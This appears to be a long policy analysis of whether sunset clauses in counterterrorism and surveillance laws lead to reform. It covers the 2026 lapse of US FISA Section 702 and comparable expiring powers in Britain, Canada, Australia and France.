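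The mechanism is real, but it is hard to find in this history. The main reform, in 2015, had Obama's support and passed with more than two-thirds of the vote in both chambers, 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. Some of those votes probably came from members who disliked the new limits but feared a lapse, so the deadline may have created the large majority. The 2020 lapse shows that voting thresholds can also work against renewal. Lauenroth defends the risk of deadlock as something that comes with majority rule, but also acknowledges that a minority can end a temporary power. Forty-one senators can block most bills, including a renewal that the majority wants. In the two-period example, making a harmful power easier to end also raises q, the chance of losing a useful one.

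The military authorizations also differ from the surveillance powers in ways unrelated to expiry dates. A surveillance power can lapse with little visible effect, especially under a continuation clause, while letting the 2001 authorization expire in 2014 would have removed the main legal basis for troops already fighting. Lauenroth accepts that the pressure to renew it would have been overwhelming, but he expects that Congress would have used the occasion to write a narrower law that openly dealt with ISIS. That is possible, and his best evidence comes from Section 702, a separate surveillance power that Congress has repeatedly renewed. But Congress faced the same choice nine times with the temporary PATRIOT Act powers and made substantive changes twice.

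## The 2026 expiry of Section 702 surveillance

Section 702 of FISA lets US intelligence agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each person. Congress passed it in 2008 with a five-year expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. These renewals are Lauenroth's best evidence that deadlines lead to reform. The section expired for the first time on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance was still running in December.

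### How the agencies obtain and search Americans' messages

A target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States and likely to have useful foreign intelligence. The agencies order a company to hand over communications to and from an email address or phone number that the target uses. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the agencies and publishes yearly figures. Its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023.

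The agencies may not target Americans or anyone inside the United States. But if a supplier in Ohio emails a targeted engineer in Dubai, the agencies collect that email along with the engineer's other messages. They can later search the stored messages for the supplier's name, email address or phone number. Each search must have a foreign-intelligence purpose and be based on specific facts, but no judge has to approve it.

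These searches are the most disputed part of the program. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* calls them an end-run around the Constitution, because the government would need a court order to target the supplier directly. Supporters answer that a search only looks through what the agencies have already lawfully collected. The FBI can search the messages of only about 3% of targets, those relevant to its full national-security investigations. Three federal appeals courts have accepted the collection itself without a warrant, but one of them held in 2019 that searching for an American is a separate act under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The trial court in that case then ruled that the government's searches were unconstitutional.

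### What the renewals changed

In December 2012 Congress extended Section 702 for five years without changes. Six months later Snowden's documents became public, and the next two renewals both added limits. After a short stopgap, the January 2018 renewal required each agency to write rules for its searches and submit them to the FISA court every year. It restricted "abouts" collection, in which the NSA had picked up messages that merely mentioned a target. It also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches that looked only for evidence of a crime.

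The last two of these limits had little immediate effect. The NSA had already suspended "abouts" collection in 2017, and the 2018 law let it resume after notifying Congress. According to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), the FBI never applied for one of the new court orders, although the Justice Department reported several violations of the requirement.

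The 2024 law went further. Congress passed it on April 20, after another stopgap, and renewed Section 702 for only two years. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) counted 56 changes. FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law banned "abouts" collection outright and, with a few exceptions, banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. But it also widened the surveillance power by making more kinds of companies subject to orders and adding international drug trafficking to the permitted purposes. An amendment to require a court order for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House by one vote.

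Congress has generally changed Section 702 when renewing it, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* points out. That supports Lauenroth, but several of the 2024 limits were already FBI policy, so the deadline added less than it might seem from the list of reforms. For example, the FBI required staff to write down their reasons before a search and had a procedure for disciplining those who repeatedly broke the rules.

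Writing a policy into law still has some value, because agencies can otherwise drop it between deadlines. In 2020 the attorney general authorized an internal audit office at the FBI by memo. In March 2025 its staff learned that the office would become part of another division and lose its senior post. The 2024 law requires the Justice Department to audit searches, so the FBI cannot remove that duty by reorganizing.

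### Why the FBI's searches fell

The number of FBI searches for Americans has fallen sharply since 2021, but the counting method has also changed. The older figures count every search, while the newer ones, in the FBI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), count each name, address or other search term once a year, however often staff use it. The newer figures cover years that run from December to November.

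| Year | Searches, older method | Search terms, newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3.4 million | – |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

On the newer method, the count fell by 52% in 2023 and by another 90% in 2024, then rose by 34% in 2025.

The largest fall in searches came in the middle of 2021, more than two years before the next expiry date. There were 3,171,012 searches in the first half of that year and 223,041 in the second. Until then the FBI's systems had included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. In June and August, at the direction of the Justice Department's leaders, the FBI changed this so that users had to opt in. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. But the first-half figure was unusually high. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight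 Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which its staff wrote without a vote of the Board, attributes almost all of those searches to one user, who had run several large batches to look for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat.

Much of the pressure for these changes came from the FISA court. In 2018 it ruled that the FBI's repeated improper searches violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Reviewers found more violations in 2020 and 2021, including searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and for members of Congress. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent".

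The court had leverage because it approves Section 702 surveillance for at most a year at a time, which in effect gives the program a second, shorter expiry date, with a judge deciding on renewal. In February 2025, the court refused to approve collection on drug trafficking until the NSA and CIA tightened their rules on Americans' information, and it approved the amended version in April. The NSA's early phone-records program had an even shorter time limit, but the president decided whether to renew it. Review by judges is not a complete safeguard either, since this court kept the wider program going through years of violations.

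The deadline may have had more effect in 2023, when Section 702 was due to expire at the end of the year. That September the FBI began requiring a written reason before each search for an American. It had an obvious interest in showing Congress that it had improved, but it was also still answering to the court. The 90% fall in 2024 is also hard to attribute to the new law alone, because the court approved the FBI's revised search rules on September 17, only about ten weeks before the counting year ended, although staff may have begun following the law earlier.

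According to staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied the decline in searches since 2023. The department suggested that paperwork, frequent audits and fear of discipline discourage staff from searching. Some officials worry that the FBI now misses threats as a result, so some justified searches may have stopped along with the unjustified ones.

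The figures for 2024 and 2025 are also incomplete. In August 2024, the Justice Department discovered that FBI staff could use a filter to pick out messages of particular people who had been in contact with a target. The FBI had not counted or audited these lookups as searches, and it disabled the tool only in early 2025. Just Security concludes that the true totals are unknown. The oversight board's staff thinks the added privacy risk was probably minimal, because the filter mostly showed users messages that their first search had already found. Even the official count of sensitive searches, which concern politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

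The expiry dates therefore explain little of the first and largest fall, and it is uncertain how much they explain of the later ones. The two-year term also gave Congress little time to learn from its reforms. The inspector general could study only one year of searches under the new law, and both the inspector general's office and the oversight board's staff warned that one year was too short to show whether the improvement would last.

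### The failed renewals of 2026

The 2024 law set Section 702 to expire on April 20, 2026. Republican leaders in Congress wanted to renew it without changes, while members of both parties wanted to add a warrant requirement. A five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal both failed. Congress instead moved the deadline to April 30, and then to June 12.

The second extension came with a deal on secrecy. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, wanted the public to see the FISA court's most recent opinion before the next debate. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence asking them to release it within 15 days. Wyden read the letter into the Congressional Record on April 30. Publication on that schedule would have left four weeks before the deadline, but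 the opinion had still not appeared in late June. The letter was only a request, though Congress could have made the extension conditional on the opinion's release.

By June the argument had shifted from searches to the choice of acting Director of National Intelligence. President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, the country's top housing regulator. Democrats saw him as a loyalist and were blocking any extension over the appointment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Can the US Block Terror Plots With Lapsed Spy Power* (2026). Some Republicans were also uneasy. NPR quoted Senate Majority Leader John Thune as saying that the country did not need a "weaponized" director (McDaniel, 2026).

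Trump urged Congress to pass a short extension but made it harder to pass one. The White House moved Pulte's start date up to June 19 and told him to begin shrinking the office. Trump also said he would oppose any extension that did not come with an election bill, according to *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension*, from the trade association ASA.

On June 11 the House voted down an extension by 198 to 218, according to *Congress Fails to Renew FISA Section 702, Creating Surveillance Uncertainty* (Miller, 2026). Attempts in the Senate also failed. That afternoon Trump nominated a federal prosecutor, Jay Clayton, as permanent director, but said Pulte would still serve "for a short while". Members had already left Washington, and Section 702 expired the next night.

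Unlike the dispute over the election bill, the dispute over the director was related to surveillance. The director and the attorney general jointly write the rules for Section 702 and submit them to the court, so a change of director is a fair reason to reconsider the power. EFF replied that the risk of abuse does not depend on one person and that Congress should change the program's structure instead. An expiry date gives bargaining power to everyone whose consent a renewal needs, and they can use it to seek whatever they want. In 2026 even the president, whose agencies depended on Section 702, tried to use the deadline to obtain something else.

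### Why the surveillance did not stop

Section 702 surveillance begins with a certification, which describes the intelligence that the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence want and the rules they will follow. If the FISA court approves it, the agencies may collect under it for up to a year. The government then sends companies directives, which are binding orders to help. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) dates the latest approval to March 17, 2026, about five weeks before Section 702's original expiry date.

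Under the 2008 law's continuation clause, any order, authorization or directive in force when Section 702 expires "shall continue in effect" until its own end date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that this keeps almost the whole system in place. Companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits, the court still supervises the program, and the old rules still apply to it. The expiry therefore left the safeguards in place along with the surveillance power.

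Before the deadline, supporters of renewal warned that the surveillance would "go dark" because companies might stop cooperating. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant rule, called this a myth. A company that refuses a valid directive faces fines of at least $250,000 a day, while one that complies has legal protection. There is also a precedent from 2008, when Yahoo resisted a directive issued under a temporary predecessor of Section 702 that had since expired. The FISA court ruled that the directive was still binding and ordered Yahoo to obey.

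That ruling makes a successful challenge unlikely, but it interpreted the clause in the earlier law, and the appeals court upheld the result without addressing whether the FISA court still had authority to enforce the directive. Congress has since strengthened the wording, but the new version has not been tested in the same way. It is less clear whether the government can send a first directive to a company that had none on June 12. The clause preserves existing directives, but it also preserves the authorization under which the government issues them, so both sides would have an argument.

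If Congress does nothing, the reprieve should end in March 2027. The government would then generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 the agencies had 606 targets under individual FISA orders, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702. They could not move most of the program to the stricter system, so the second deadline is far more serious than the first.

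Expiry might also move some surveillance outside the statute. On June 6 Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the administration to find other ways of collecting the intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order to fill the gap. The government's surveillance after September 2001 also began on the president's authority alone. Nobody has tested in court how far a president could go in replacing Section 702 after Congress let it lapse. Such a replacement might have no expiry date and less supervision by judges.

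### The defense bill and the next deadline

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702. A plan emerged to add the renewal to the annual defense bill, which had carried the repeal of the Iraq war authorization a year earlier. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both senior Democrats on intelligence, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) said the new Democratic majority would probably reform the program.

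More than 25 advocacy groups objected on November 12 that adding the renewal to the defense bill while the two chambers reconciled their versions would avoid a proper debate and vote. Negotiators had not settled the question by November 18, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4, reported no decision since. The court opinion that senators had wanted released in May was still secret. Almost six months after its expiry date, Section 702 was no longer in force, but the surveillance program was still in daily use.

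The continuation clause postponed most of the consequences of failing to agree. An approval from March 17 would have covered nearly eleven months after the original deadline of April 20, and it covered about nine months after June 12. The Brennan Center cited this coverage when it told Congress that it had plenty of time. The clause helped members who wanted a warrant rule resist a renewal without one, because they could answer the warning that surveillance would stop. But holding out gained them nothing, since the FBI could keep searching Americans' messages without a warrant.

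Even so, this clause is better designed than the one in the PATRIOT Act, which applies to investigations that may stay open for decades. The Section 702 clause applies to approvals that last at most a year, so Congress knows roughly when the surveillance has to end. A drafter could make the first deadline matter more by shortening the reprieve to, for example, 60 days. That would put real pressure on Congress, but it would also put a useful program at risk. Section 702 contributed to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025, and with the shorter reprieve, a quarrel over an election bill could have shut it down by August.

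A narrower option would be to let collection on foreigners continue for the full year but suspend searches for Americans from the day the law expires, unless a judge approves them. If Congress deadlocked, the government would then lose the disputed practice rather than the whole program. The rule would need exceptions for emergencies and for people the FBI is trying to protect. In 2025 the FBI used at least 786 of its 7,413 search terms mainly to protect the American concerned, such as a possible victim of a cyberattack.

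## Counterterrorism expiry dates in Britain, Canada, Australia and France

In the United States, either chamber of Congress can end a temporary power by failing to pass a renewal. Governments in Britain, Canada, Australia and France usually command a majority in the lower house, so they can normally renew any power they want to keep. They must still hold a debate and a vote, but an expiry date is likely to end a power mainly when the government lacks a majority, changes hands or loses interest. These countries' counterterrorism laws since 2001 have mostly followed this pattern, although judges also forced several changes.

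### Britain's detention of foreign suspects

Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 let the home secretary detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial. It applied to people the home secretary suspected of international terrorism but could not deport, usually because they risked torture in their own country. The powers would lapse after 15 months unless both houses of Parliament approved an order continuing them, for up to a year at a time. They would end for good in November 2006.

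Parliament approved such orders in 2003 and 2004. Only four members spoke in the 2003 House of Lords debate, including the minister who had proposed the order, as the legal researcher Jessie Blackbourn recounts in PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). Before the 2004 renewal, a committee of senior politicians had reviewed the act and urged the government to replace the detention powers quickly. Under an unusual clause in the act, any provision the committee named would lapse after six months unless both houses had debated the committee's report. The committee named the entire act, but both houses held the debate, and that was enough to keep everything in force.

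The renewals had left the detention power in place, but a court challenge to it succeeded. On December 16, 2004, the House of Lords, whose senior judges were then Britain's highest court, ruled eight to one for nine detainees. The government had left British suspects at liberty while detaining foreigners who posed a similar threat, and the judges found this discriminatory and disproportionate to the danger. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so the judges could only declare the power incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The law remained valid, and most of the detainees stayed in custody for almost three more months.

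The powers were next due to lapse in mid-March 2005. To keep them, ministers would have had to ask both houses to renew a form of detention that the country's highest court had just condemned. Parliament passed a replacement on March 11 instead. The government was responding to the ruling, but the expiry date limited how long it could wait.

### From control orders to today's restrictions

The replacement, the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, created control orders, which let the home secretary impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors, phones and internet access without a criminal conviction. They applied to British citizens as well as foreigners, so the government ended the discrimination partly by exposing more people to a milder restriction.

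Members of the upper chamber wanted the new act to expire but settled for an annual renewal vote. Parliament renewed control orders every year until 2011, and 52 people were subject to them in total. Court rulings again limited the power more than the renewal votes did. In 2007 the highest court ruled that an 18-hour daily curfew amounted to unlawful imprisonment, and in 2009 it ruled that suspects must be told enough of the case against them to answer it.

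After the May 2010 election, the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both criticized control orders in opposition, formed a government and replaced the orders in December 2011 with terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs). A TPIM originally lasted at most two years, and ministers could no longer force a suspect to move to another town. Parliament restored forced relocation in 2015 and raised the maximum duration to five years in 2021.

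The 2011 act also replaced the annual vote with one every five years. Parliament renewed the powers in 2016 and 2021. The Home Office's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 (Continuation) Order 2021* (2021) keeps them in force until the end of December 13, 2026, and another order could extend them for up to five more years. Only two people were under TPIMs on November 30, 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 September 2025 to 30 November 2025)* (2026). But in 2026, the year the powers were due to expire, Parliament widened the definition of weapons that suspects may not have, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 counter terrorism and national security factsheet*.

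One British expiry date did reduce police powers. The Terrorism Act 2006 doubled the time that police could hold a terrorism suspect before charge, from 14 days to 28, but the longer limit depended on regular renewal orders. The new government renewed it for six months in 2010, then let it lapse in January 2011. Police had not held anyone for more than 14 days since 2007. Ministers also published a draft bill that Parliament could pass quickly to restore the 28-day limit in an emergency. This was a sensible precaution against a premature lapse, and few of the other laws here had one like it.

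The government already wanted to reduce the limit to 14 days, and it made that limit permanent law in 2012. The expiry date brought the reduction forward by more than a year because ministers didn't have to act for it to take effect.

### A temporary data law and its permanent successor

In April 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. British ministers feared that companies would start deleting the records, and in July they took a replacement, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014, through Parliament in four days. The act let the government order companies to keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for up to 12 months. It was to expire on December 31, 2016.

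The interval improved the second decision, much as Gersen's theory predicts, by giving lawmakers far more information and time than they had in 2014. The 2014 act required the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation to examine the country's surveillance powers, and his long report appeared in June 2015. The government then published a draft bill, which a committee of both houses studied before Parliament passed the final version.

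Parliament used the second decision to make the power permanent and broader. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had no expiry date and let the government make companies keep "internet connection records", which show what online services a person has used. In return, a judge now had to approve each order to a company to retain data. A 2023 review under the act's review clause led to a 2024 law that loosened some of the rules on bulk data.

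A short-lived law can also expire before the courts give a final ruling on it, while its successor continues the same practice. Ten days before the 2014 act expired, the EU court ruled that member states could not require companies to retain everyone's data indiscriminately. In January 2018, more than a year after the act expired, a British appeal court confirmed that it had broken EU law. Campaigners had to bring a new case against the act's successor, which they partly won that April. Later that year the government set up an independent office to approve most requests for the data.

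### Why Canada's powers lapsed in 2007

Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of December 2001 created two unusual powers. In an investigative hearing, a judge could force someone who might know about terrorist activity to answer questions. Preventive arrest let police hold a suspect for up to 72 hours, after which a judge could impose conditions on the person's release. According to the Library of Parliament, the powers would end on the 15th sitting day after December 31, 2006, unless both houses passed a resolution to extend them.

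On February 27, 2007, the House of Commons voted 159–124 against a three-year extension sought by Stephen Harper's minority government, and the powers lapsed on March 1. This is the only case in this section of a parliament refusing a renewal the government had asked for. The Liberals, who had introduced the powers while in government in 2001, voted against the extension with the support of the New Democratic Party and the Bloc Québécois, according to JURIST's *Canada House of Commons blocks extension of anti-terror provisions* (2007).

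Nobody had used either power, and *Parliament scraps anti-terror measures* (Ljunggren, 2007) reported that opponents gave this as their reason for ending them. Prosecutors had once sought an investigative hearing about the 1985 Air India bombing. The Supreme Court upheld the power in June 2004, but the hearing never took place. Courts therefore had no part in the lapse, and security agencies could not point to any case in which the powers had helped.

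It also mattered that members could not amend the resolution, which could only extend the sections as they stood. A Liberal speaker in the House of Commons of Canada said the provisions should lapse "because they are flawed", but accepted that some were worthwhile. The committees that reviewed the act had supported an extension with changes. Members who agreed with the committees had to choose between extending provisions they thought defective and letting them lapse.

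The reviews also came too late to resolve this. A Senate committee recommended a three-year extension only on February 22, five days before the vote, and the Commons subcommittee's final report was still not available when the vote took place, according to openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code*. The government argued that three years would give it time to read both reports and respond. The request was reasonable, but the opposition had enough votes to defeat it and no obligation to trust the government.

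### Canada's powers since the lapse

The six years without the powers give some evidence of how much they were needed. Canadian police had arrested members of the "Toronto 18", a group planning truck bombings, in 2006, and prosecutors obtained eleven convictions by 2010 without using either power. This suggests that ordinary criminal law could handle the most serious plot of the period, but it is only weak evidence about rarer cases in which a witness refuses to talk or an attack is hours away.

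The government began trying to restore both powers in October 2007, with a bill that added safeguards. It succeeded only after the Conservatives won a majority in 2011, and the powers returned in July 2013 with a five-year limit. After attackers killed two soldiers in October 2014, Parliament made preventive arrest easier to use and raised the maximum detention to seven days.

Both powers lapsed again on October 25, 2018, this time under a majority Liberal government and without being voted down. The government's own national-security bill was still before Parliament then and became law only in June 2019. The new law repealed investigative hearings, which the Government of Canada's *Strengthening Security and Protecting Rights* said critics had long considered excessive and unnecessary. It also brought back preventive arrest after an eight-month gap, with a stricter test that requires police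 to suspect that the restriction is "necessary" to prevent a terrorist act.

According to the Attorney General of Canada, the restored power would end on June 21, 2024, unless Parliament extended it first. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2024), in the version current in June 2026, still includes the section, but that doesn't settle whether the power is in force, because an expired section stays in the Code until Parliament repeals it. The section on investigative hearings was expired but still in the Code between October 2018 and June 2019. Such an expiry date is poorly drafted because it leaves citizens and police reading a text that may no longer apply.

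### Seven extensions in Australia

In 2003, Australia gave its domestic intelligence service, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), two kinds of warrant. A questioning warrant could compel anyone with relevant information, suspect or not, to answer questions, with up to five years in prison for refusing. A questioning and detention warrant also allowed the authorities to hold the person for up to a week. Both powers were due to expire in July 2006.

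| Law passed | New expiry date | Main changes to the powers |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | July 2006 | Parliament creates both warrants |
| 2006 | July 2016 | Clearer rules and some added safeguards |
| 2014 | September 2018 | Questioning no longer a last resort |
| 2018 | September 2019 | None |
| 2019 | September 2020 | None |
| 2020 | September 2025 | Detention warrants abolished; questioning widened to spying and foreign interference |
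| 2025 | March 2027 | None |
| 2026 | Three years after the act takes effect | Questioning widened to four more subjects |

According to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, which reviews Australia's intelligence laws, ASIO obtained 15 warrants under the powers before the first deadline, one between 2007 and 2020, and four in the two years after the 2020 changes. It obtained none in the three years to June 2025, and it never used a detention warrant. These numbers may understate the effect of the questioning power, because people may talk voluntarily if they know that ASIO could compel them, but this effect would be hard to measure.

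In 2005 the joint committee's predecessor found the questioning power useful but wrote that such powers "should not be seen as a permanent part of the Australian legal landscape". It recommended a new expiry date in five years. The government chose ten years, and no parliamentary committee reviewed the whole scheme again until 2018.

In the meantime, Australia had created an independent monitor of its national-security laws. The first monitor, Bret Walker, read the file on every questioning warrant and concluded in 2012 that the questioning power worked. He recommended dropping the rule that ASIO could use it only as a last resort, and abolishing detention warrants because less restrictive alternatives existed. The government did not have to follow his advice, and in 2014 Parliament made questioning easier, as he had recommended, but kept detention warrants.

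Walker's successor repeated the call for abolition in 2016, and the joint committee agreed in 2018. Parliament abolished detention warrants in 2020, eight years after Walker had recommended it, and replaced them with a narrower power to seize people and bring them in for questioning. The same law lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14 and let the attorney general issue warrants without an independent authority.

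The expiry dates probably helped to end detention warrants, since the government had to keep returning to Parliament while it redrafted the scheme. But the reviewers made the case for abolition, and ASIO was losing a power it had never used. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) had predicted that the expiry date and reviews would have hardly any effect on the detention or questioning powers, because political considerations would decide the matter. That prediction was too pessimistic about detention but closer to the truth about questioning, which Parliament renewed at every deadline and expanded at several.

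### The 2026 decision on questioning

A new statutory review began in September 2023 and was still unfinished when an election was called and the lower house was dissolved in March 2025. The powers were due to expire that September. The government proposed an 18-month extension in July and in late August asked the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security to examine it. The committee decided not to take evidence because so little time was left, according to its *Review of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 1) 2025* (2025). The extension passed three days before the deadline.

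A second bill would have made questioning permanent and allowed it for every kind of threat within ASIO's remit. In February 2026 the committee supported making it permanent and made four recommendations for stronger safeguards, according to Parliament of Australia's *Tackling terrorism* (2026). The lower house passed the bill that month, but opposition from smaller parties in the Senate and from campaigners led the government to drop the permanent powers in June. The version that passed on August 20 expires after three years, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026).

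The new law lets ASIO question adults about sabotage, the promotion of communal violence, attacks on the defense system and serious threats to the border. ASIO can still question children as young as 14 about politically motivated violence, although it suggested in 2024 that Parliament drop warrants for minors.

Critics therefore got another expiry date while the government got a wider power. This resembles the exchange that Berman warned about in the United States. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams describe a similar objection in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2013), that such clauses are the "spoonful of sugar" that helps bad laws through Parliament. But Labor, the opposition Coalition and One Nation all supported this bill, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor and Coalition to guillotine super-sized ASIO secret interrogation powers* (2026), so a permanent version could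 probably have passed too. If so, the expiry date is a small gain for the critics and wasn't needed to pass the wider power.

### France's two-year emergency

A French law of 1955 lets the government declare a state of emergency for 12 days. Only Parliament can extend it, and each extension must have an end date. President François Hollande's government declared one on the night of November 13, 2015, when gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The interior minister could then place people under house arrest, and prefects, the state's local representatives, could order searches of homes, both without a judge's prior approval.

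Parliament extended the emergency six times, for two to about seven months each time. The National Assembly, which has 577 members, approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, the second by 212 to 31 and the third by 46 to 20. The falling turnout shows that attention faded quickly, though the powers were also shrinking. The third extension, in May 2016, no longer allowed searches without a judge's approval.

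On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would end on July 26. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week Parliament extended the emergency for six months and brought back the searches. In the end it lasted another 15 months, even though the Nice attack had happened while it was in force.

Evidence that France's state of emergency was useful was mixed. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches, most of them in the first months. A parliamentary inquiry into the attacks reported in July 2016 that the emergency had some effect, but that the effect seemed to fade quickly. Suspects had presumably learned to expect a search. Officials also used the powers for purposes other than counterterrorism, placing 24 environmental activists under house arrest around the 2015 Paris climate conference.

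French courts limited the emergency powers but did not end the state of emergency. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council, which can strike down French laws, ruled that police could not copy data from computers during a search without a judge's permission. The law passed after the Nice attack let police copy data again but required a judge to authorize any use of it. Like the British detention ruling, this decision led the government to design a version of the power that judges would accept.

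### How the emergency became ordinary law

Emmanuel Macron won the presidency in May 2017, and the new government asked for one last extension, to November 1. It needed the time to pass a permanent counterterrorism law, which Macron signed on October 30. Four measures in that law came from the emergency in a milder form:

- Prefects can set up security zones around places and events at risk of attack.
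- Prefects can close places of worship where preaching or activities encourage terrorism.
- The interior minister can confine a suspect to a town or a larger area, where the emergency had allowed confinement to the home.
- Prefects can have homes searched, but only with a judge's permission.

These measures were due to expire on December 31, 2020. A Senate group that had monitored them recommended keeping them, with changes. Parliament first extended them to July 31, 2021, because the pandemic had delayed the debate. It then made all four permanent in a law dated July 30, one day before they would have expired. The Constitutional Council struck out one expansion, which would have let ministers impose restrictions on some released prisoners for two years instead of one. Parliament later used a similar trial period for automated video surveillance.

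The state of emergency ended on schedule, so a count of expired powers would include it as a success. It is better to measure how much restriction remained. Suppose the permanent measures do a quarter as much harm per year as the emergency did. The emergency lasted about two years, so its successors would match its total harm after eight years. Supporters could answer that the four measures are useful, that judges control the most intrusive one, and that France would otherwise have kept extending the full emergency after each new attack. The last point is plausible given what happened after Nice, but it also means that France had to pass a permanent law to end the emergency.

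### Which endings the expiry dates caused

An expiry date caused a power to end only if the power would otherwise have continued. Whether it would have depends on what the government wanted, what the courts had ruled and whether anyone was using the power.

| Power that ended | Date | Main cause | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British detention of foreign suspects | March 2005 | Court ruling, hastened by the expiry date | Control orders |
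| British 28-day detention before charge | January 2011 | New government and disuse, hastened by the expiry date | The earlier 14-day limit |
| British control orders | December 2011 | Election | TPIMs |
| British data act of 2014 | December 2016 | Expiry date | Broader permanent law |
| Both Canadian powers | March 2007 | Expiry date, under a minority government | Nothing until 2013 |
| Canadian investigative hearings | October 2018 | Expiry date, then repeal by a government that did not want them | Nothing |
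| Australian detention warrants | 2020 | Reviews and disuse | Power to bring people to questioning |
| French state of emergency | November 2017 | Expiry date, once a successor was ready | Milder permanent measures |

The Canadian vote of 2007 is the clearest case for expiry dates. Because the powers were due to expire, a majority in one house was enough to end them. Otherwise, the opposition would have had to pass a repeal bill through both houses, and the Senate's own committee favored keeping the powers. Lauenroth describes the same advantage in the American system, but Canada is a better example because the government openly fought for renewal and lost.

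Unused powers were easier to end, since no agency could show what it would lose, but disuse did not guarantee an ending. ASIO kept its questioning warrant power despite going more than a decade without seeking a warrant. Heavily used powers generally ended only when the government had a replacement. The French authorities, for example, gave up their emergency searches for a version that required a judge's approval.

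When judges ruled against a power, they had to say what was wrong with it, and that shaped its replacement. British ministers learned that they could not single out foreigners, and French police learned that they needed a judge's permission to use people's data. An expiry date forces a decision but gives no guidance on what should change. However, a court has to wait for someone to bring a case, and unlike a detainee, someone whose phone company has kept his records may never notice.

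### What studies of renewal debates found

Researchers have compared renewal debates by checking the parliamentary record for how many members attended, how long they spoke and what information they had. Blackbourn did this for Britain and found that Commons debates on renewing counterterrorism powers usually had a limit of 90 minutes, and that members spent much of that time complaining about the limit. Only 13 MPs attended the first Commons debate on renewing control orders, in 2006.

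The 2016 renewal of TPIMs received even less scrutiny, although a minister had told Parliament in 2011 to expect a "considered review" after five years. A committee spent 32 minutes discussing whether to extend the powers for five more years, and the full Commons then approved the extension without debate. The government had published its figures on current TPIMs an hour and a half before the committee met, and opposition members seemed unaware of them.

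Several members said that they lacked the evidence to judge a power, though thin debates can also mean that members are content with it, and the opposition did support TPIMs in 2016. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) cites a 2009 debate on 28-day detention in which Baroness Neville-Jones refused to support a change because nobody had told the house enough about the current threat. The paper measures the debates against a fixed standard, which is a retrospective review of whether a law is lawful, effective and appropriate, and concludes that most fell short.

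Before Canada's 2007 renewal vote, parliamentary committees heard many witnesses from government, review bodies and civil society. In *Better Late Than Never*, published by the Canadian policy institute IRPP, the legal scholar Kent Roach thought the committees' work covered a wide range of problems. But the Commons committee's recommendations played a negligible role in the renewal debate, in which all sides behaved in a partisan way. Canada's Parliament, the only one that refused a renewal, therefore did not do so through careful review. *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law* (Forcese, 2008) compared Canada's system with those of Britain and Australia and found that members of Parliament lack the time, the resources and sometimes the will to examine large security laws.

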